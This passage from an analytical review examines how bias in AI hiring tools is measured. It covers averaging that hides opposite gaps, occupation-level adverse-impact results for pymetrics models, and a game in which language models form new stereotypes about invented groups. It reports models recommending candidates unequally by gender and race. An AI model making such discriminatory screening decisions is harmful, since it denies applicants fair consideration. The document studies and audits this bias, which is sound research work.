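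| Occupation | Model A, link | Model A, gap | Model B, link | Model B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | −6 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| Electrician | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Librarian | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Model A appears perfectly fair when judged by its average gap, while model B appears biased. Model A also has much stronger associations, so comparing the size of the associations with the average gap would suggest that stronger associations go with fairer decisions. Ignoring the signs of the gaps reverses this conclusion. Within model A, the associations predict the gaps almost perfectly, but averaging the gaps removes that relationship. Averaging the associations with their signs would not help, because both models would then have an association score of zero.

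The average gap also depends on which jobs people apply for. If each job receives a quarter of the applications, model A's average gap is 0. If the mechanic and electrician jobs receive 40 per cent each and the other two 10 per cent each, the average gap is −2.4 points, although the model treats every application as before.

Because the gaps in the *PNAS* study followed the share of women in each occupation, association scores might predict them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between that share and the association scores of fixed word vectors. But two quantities can both be related to a third without being closely related to each other. If a is the correlation between association scores and the share of women, and g is the correlation between that share and the screening gaps, the correlation between association scores and gaps must lie in this range:

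a × g ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − g²)]

With a = 0.90 and an assumed g of 0.5, the range is 0.07 to 0.83, so the association scores could be almost useless or very informative. A researcher would have to measure one model's associations and screening gaps separately and compare them occupation by occupation to find out which.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar pattern with several mid-sized open models and 332,044 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, a model recommended whether to call back a woman or an equally qualified man. Women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in female-associated ones. Overall, most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

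Carrasco Farré suggests that the cancelling explains why earlier studies of hiring bias contradicted one another. It may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, a male-dominated field where the occupational pattern would predict that models favour men, but their models favoured women. Differences between the models and prompts probably matter too.

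Instructions are a poor way to correct gaps that favour women in some occupations and men in others. Carrasco Farré reports that telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect in the *PNAS* study, while telling them to favour women changed scores by more than 20 per cent. An instruction that raises every woman's score would also widen the gap where women already have the advantage. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time.

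Bias also accumulated across the writing and screening stages. A matched audit that changes only the names on finished résumés can't detect bias from the writing stage, because the rest of the text is the same in both versions. An association test run only on the screening model would also miss it if the candidate had used a different model to write the résumé.

### A vendor's hiring models in use

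Averaging real hiring recommendations can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Its models, which are not language models, score how applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.

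For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended, and the rest are unlikely to be considered further. Bommasani and colleagues compared recommendation rates between racial groups, using the adverse impact test from US employment guidance. A position fails the test if a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most recommended group and the difference is statistically significant.

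| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Every group passes when the positions are combined, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported earlier, and failures appear only when each position is tested separately. The last column covers positions where at least 30 applicants reported belonging to the group, and it corrects for the number of tests. For Black applicants, 82 of 772 positions failed. These positions were popular and received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.7 per cent.

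Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The summary gives 26 and 15 per cent as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7 per cent of Black applicants and 18.5 per cent of Asian applicants.

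These are real recommendations with real consequences, but the data can't establish where the gaps came from. There are at least three possible sources:

- **The employer** chooses which staff serve as examples of success, and their style of play may be more common in some groups than in others.
- **The vendor** designs the games and the training method, and tries to remove bias from each model.
- **The applicants** differ from one position to the next. Even a single model could produce a gap in one position and none in another if different people applied.

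A matched audit avoids the last problem by giving a model identical applications. Bommasani and colleagues could hold the applicants constant in another way, because the models always give the same score to the same gameplay. They sampled 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. They used this simulation to study repeated rejection and found that 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. The same method could compare racial gaps between models, but it would need a much larger sample, because at the rate in the full dataset, theirs would include only about 34 people who reported being Black.

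The results are also uncertain because about 62 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the table. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true amount of adverse impact to be larger, since many positions had too few reports to test. The adverse-impact results show unequal recommendations, but they don't compare the tools with human screening of the same applicants. They therefore can't establish whether the tools increase racial bias, as Stanford HAI's summary says, or whether the employers would have been fairer without them.

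The study shows that a hiring system can produce unequal outcomes without any associations learned from text. It can't test whether association scores predict decisions, because an association test for words doesn't apply to a model that scores gameplay. With similar records from a vendor of language models, a researcher could compare association scores with outcomes for each position, though differences between applicants could still distort the result.

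Some products would make this easier to study than pymetrics's custom models. Havinga notes that the maker of the decision model Jev provides the same weights to every customer. If two employers used the same version of Jev and had different gaps, the difference would have to come from the applicants, the prompts, the cut-offs or the way the employers used the answers.

### Stereotypes that form during the task

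An association test run before deployment can also miss a bias that develops later. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had run with people. The model assigns candidates from four invented ethnic groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) to jobs and learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded. In the main version, every group has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

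The January 2026 version of the paper lists 16 models, while Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, counts 15. The models come from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into different kinds of job. Higher scores mean more sorting. Random assignment scores 0.25, because chance alone makes a small sample uneven. People scored 0.84 and frontier models scored 1.39.

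The likely cause is that the models explore too little. Suppose a player hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds, and then keeps hiring Tufa doctors until one fails. If 90 per cent of hires succeed, the first failure comes after an average of ten hires. By then the player has plenty of evidence that Tufa make good doctors and none about the other groups. If only 10 per cent succeed, the first failure usually comes at once, so the player soon tries another group. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10 per cent, the models did sort the groups less, although most still sorted them more than random assignment would.

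The models' conclusions were unreliable even when the groups really differed. In another version, each group had a 90 per cent success rate at its best kind of job and 75 per cent at its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3 per cent of the time, while guessing among the four groups would give 25 per cent. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference.

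An association test run before the main game would have found little, because the groups were invented and equally able. The jobs each group ended up in generally varied between runs, as expected if early luck decided them. They varied less when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first, so it may have had some initial leaning towards particular names.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), another study of stereotypes that emerge as models interact, includes a check of this kind. When only numbers identified the workers, the models linked workers with jobs almost uniformly. When the workers had names, ages and descriptions of their appearance, but no listed qualifications, the scores for how well a person suited a job ranged from 0.06 to 0.52.

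Single-question task tests may also miss the problem. Wu and colleagues found that models that scored better on BBQ tended to sort the groups more strongly. BBQ rewards a model for not guessing when it lacks evidence. In the game, the model does have evidence, but it is misleading because the model's own choices determine what it observes.

As in other decision tests, relevant information about individuals reduced the effect of group membership. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the average sorting score by 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which have little bearing on how someone will fare, lowered it by 0.42. Changing the goal to give the models credit for diverse assignments had more effect than general appeals to fairness, and almost all of the models then sorted the groups less than random assignment would.

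The game shows that a model can make biased decisions without an earlier association, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real hiring. The effect depends on the model seeing the results of its past choices. A tool that scores each application in a new conversation, with no record of earlier hires, can't learn from early luck. Existing stereotypes could matter more with real groups, because they might affect who gets the first chance at each job. A researcher could test this by measuring a model's associations, running the game with real groups, and checking whether the associations predict the early assignments and whether those assignments persist.
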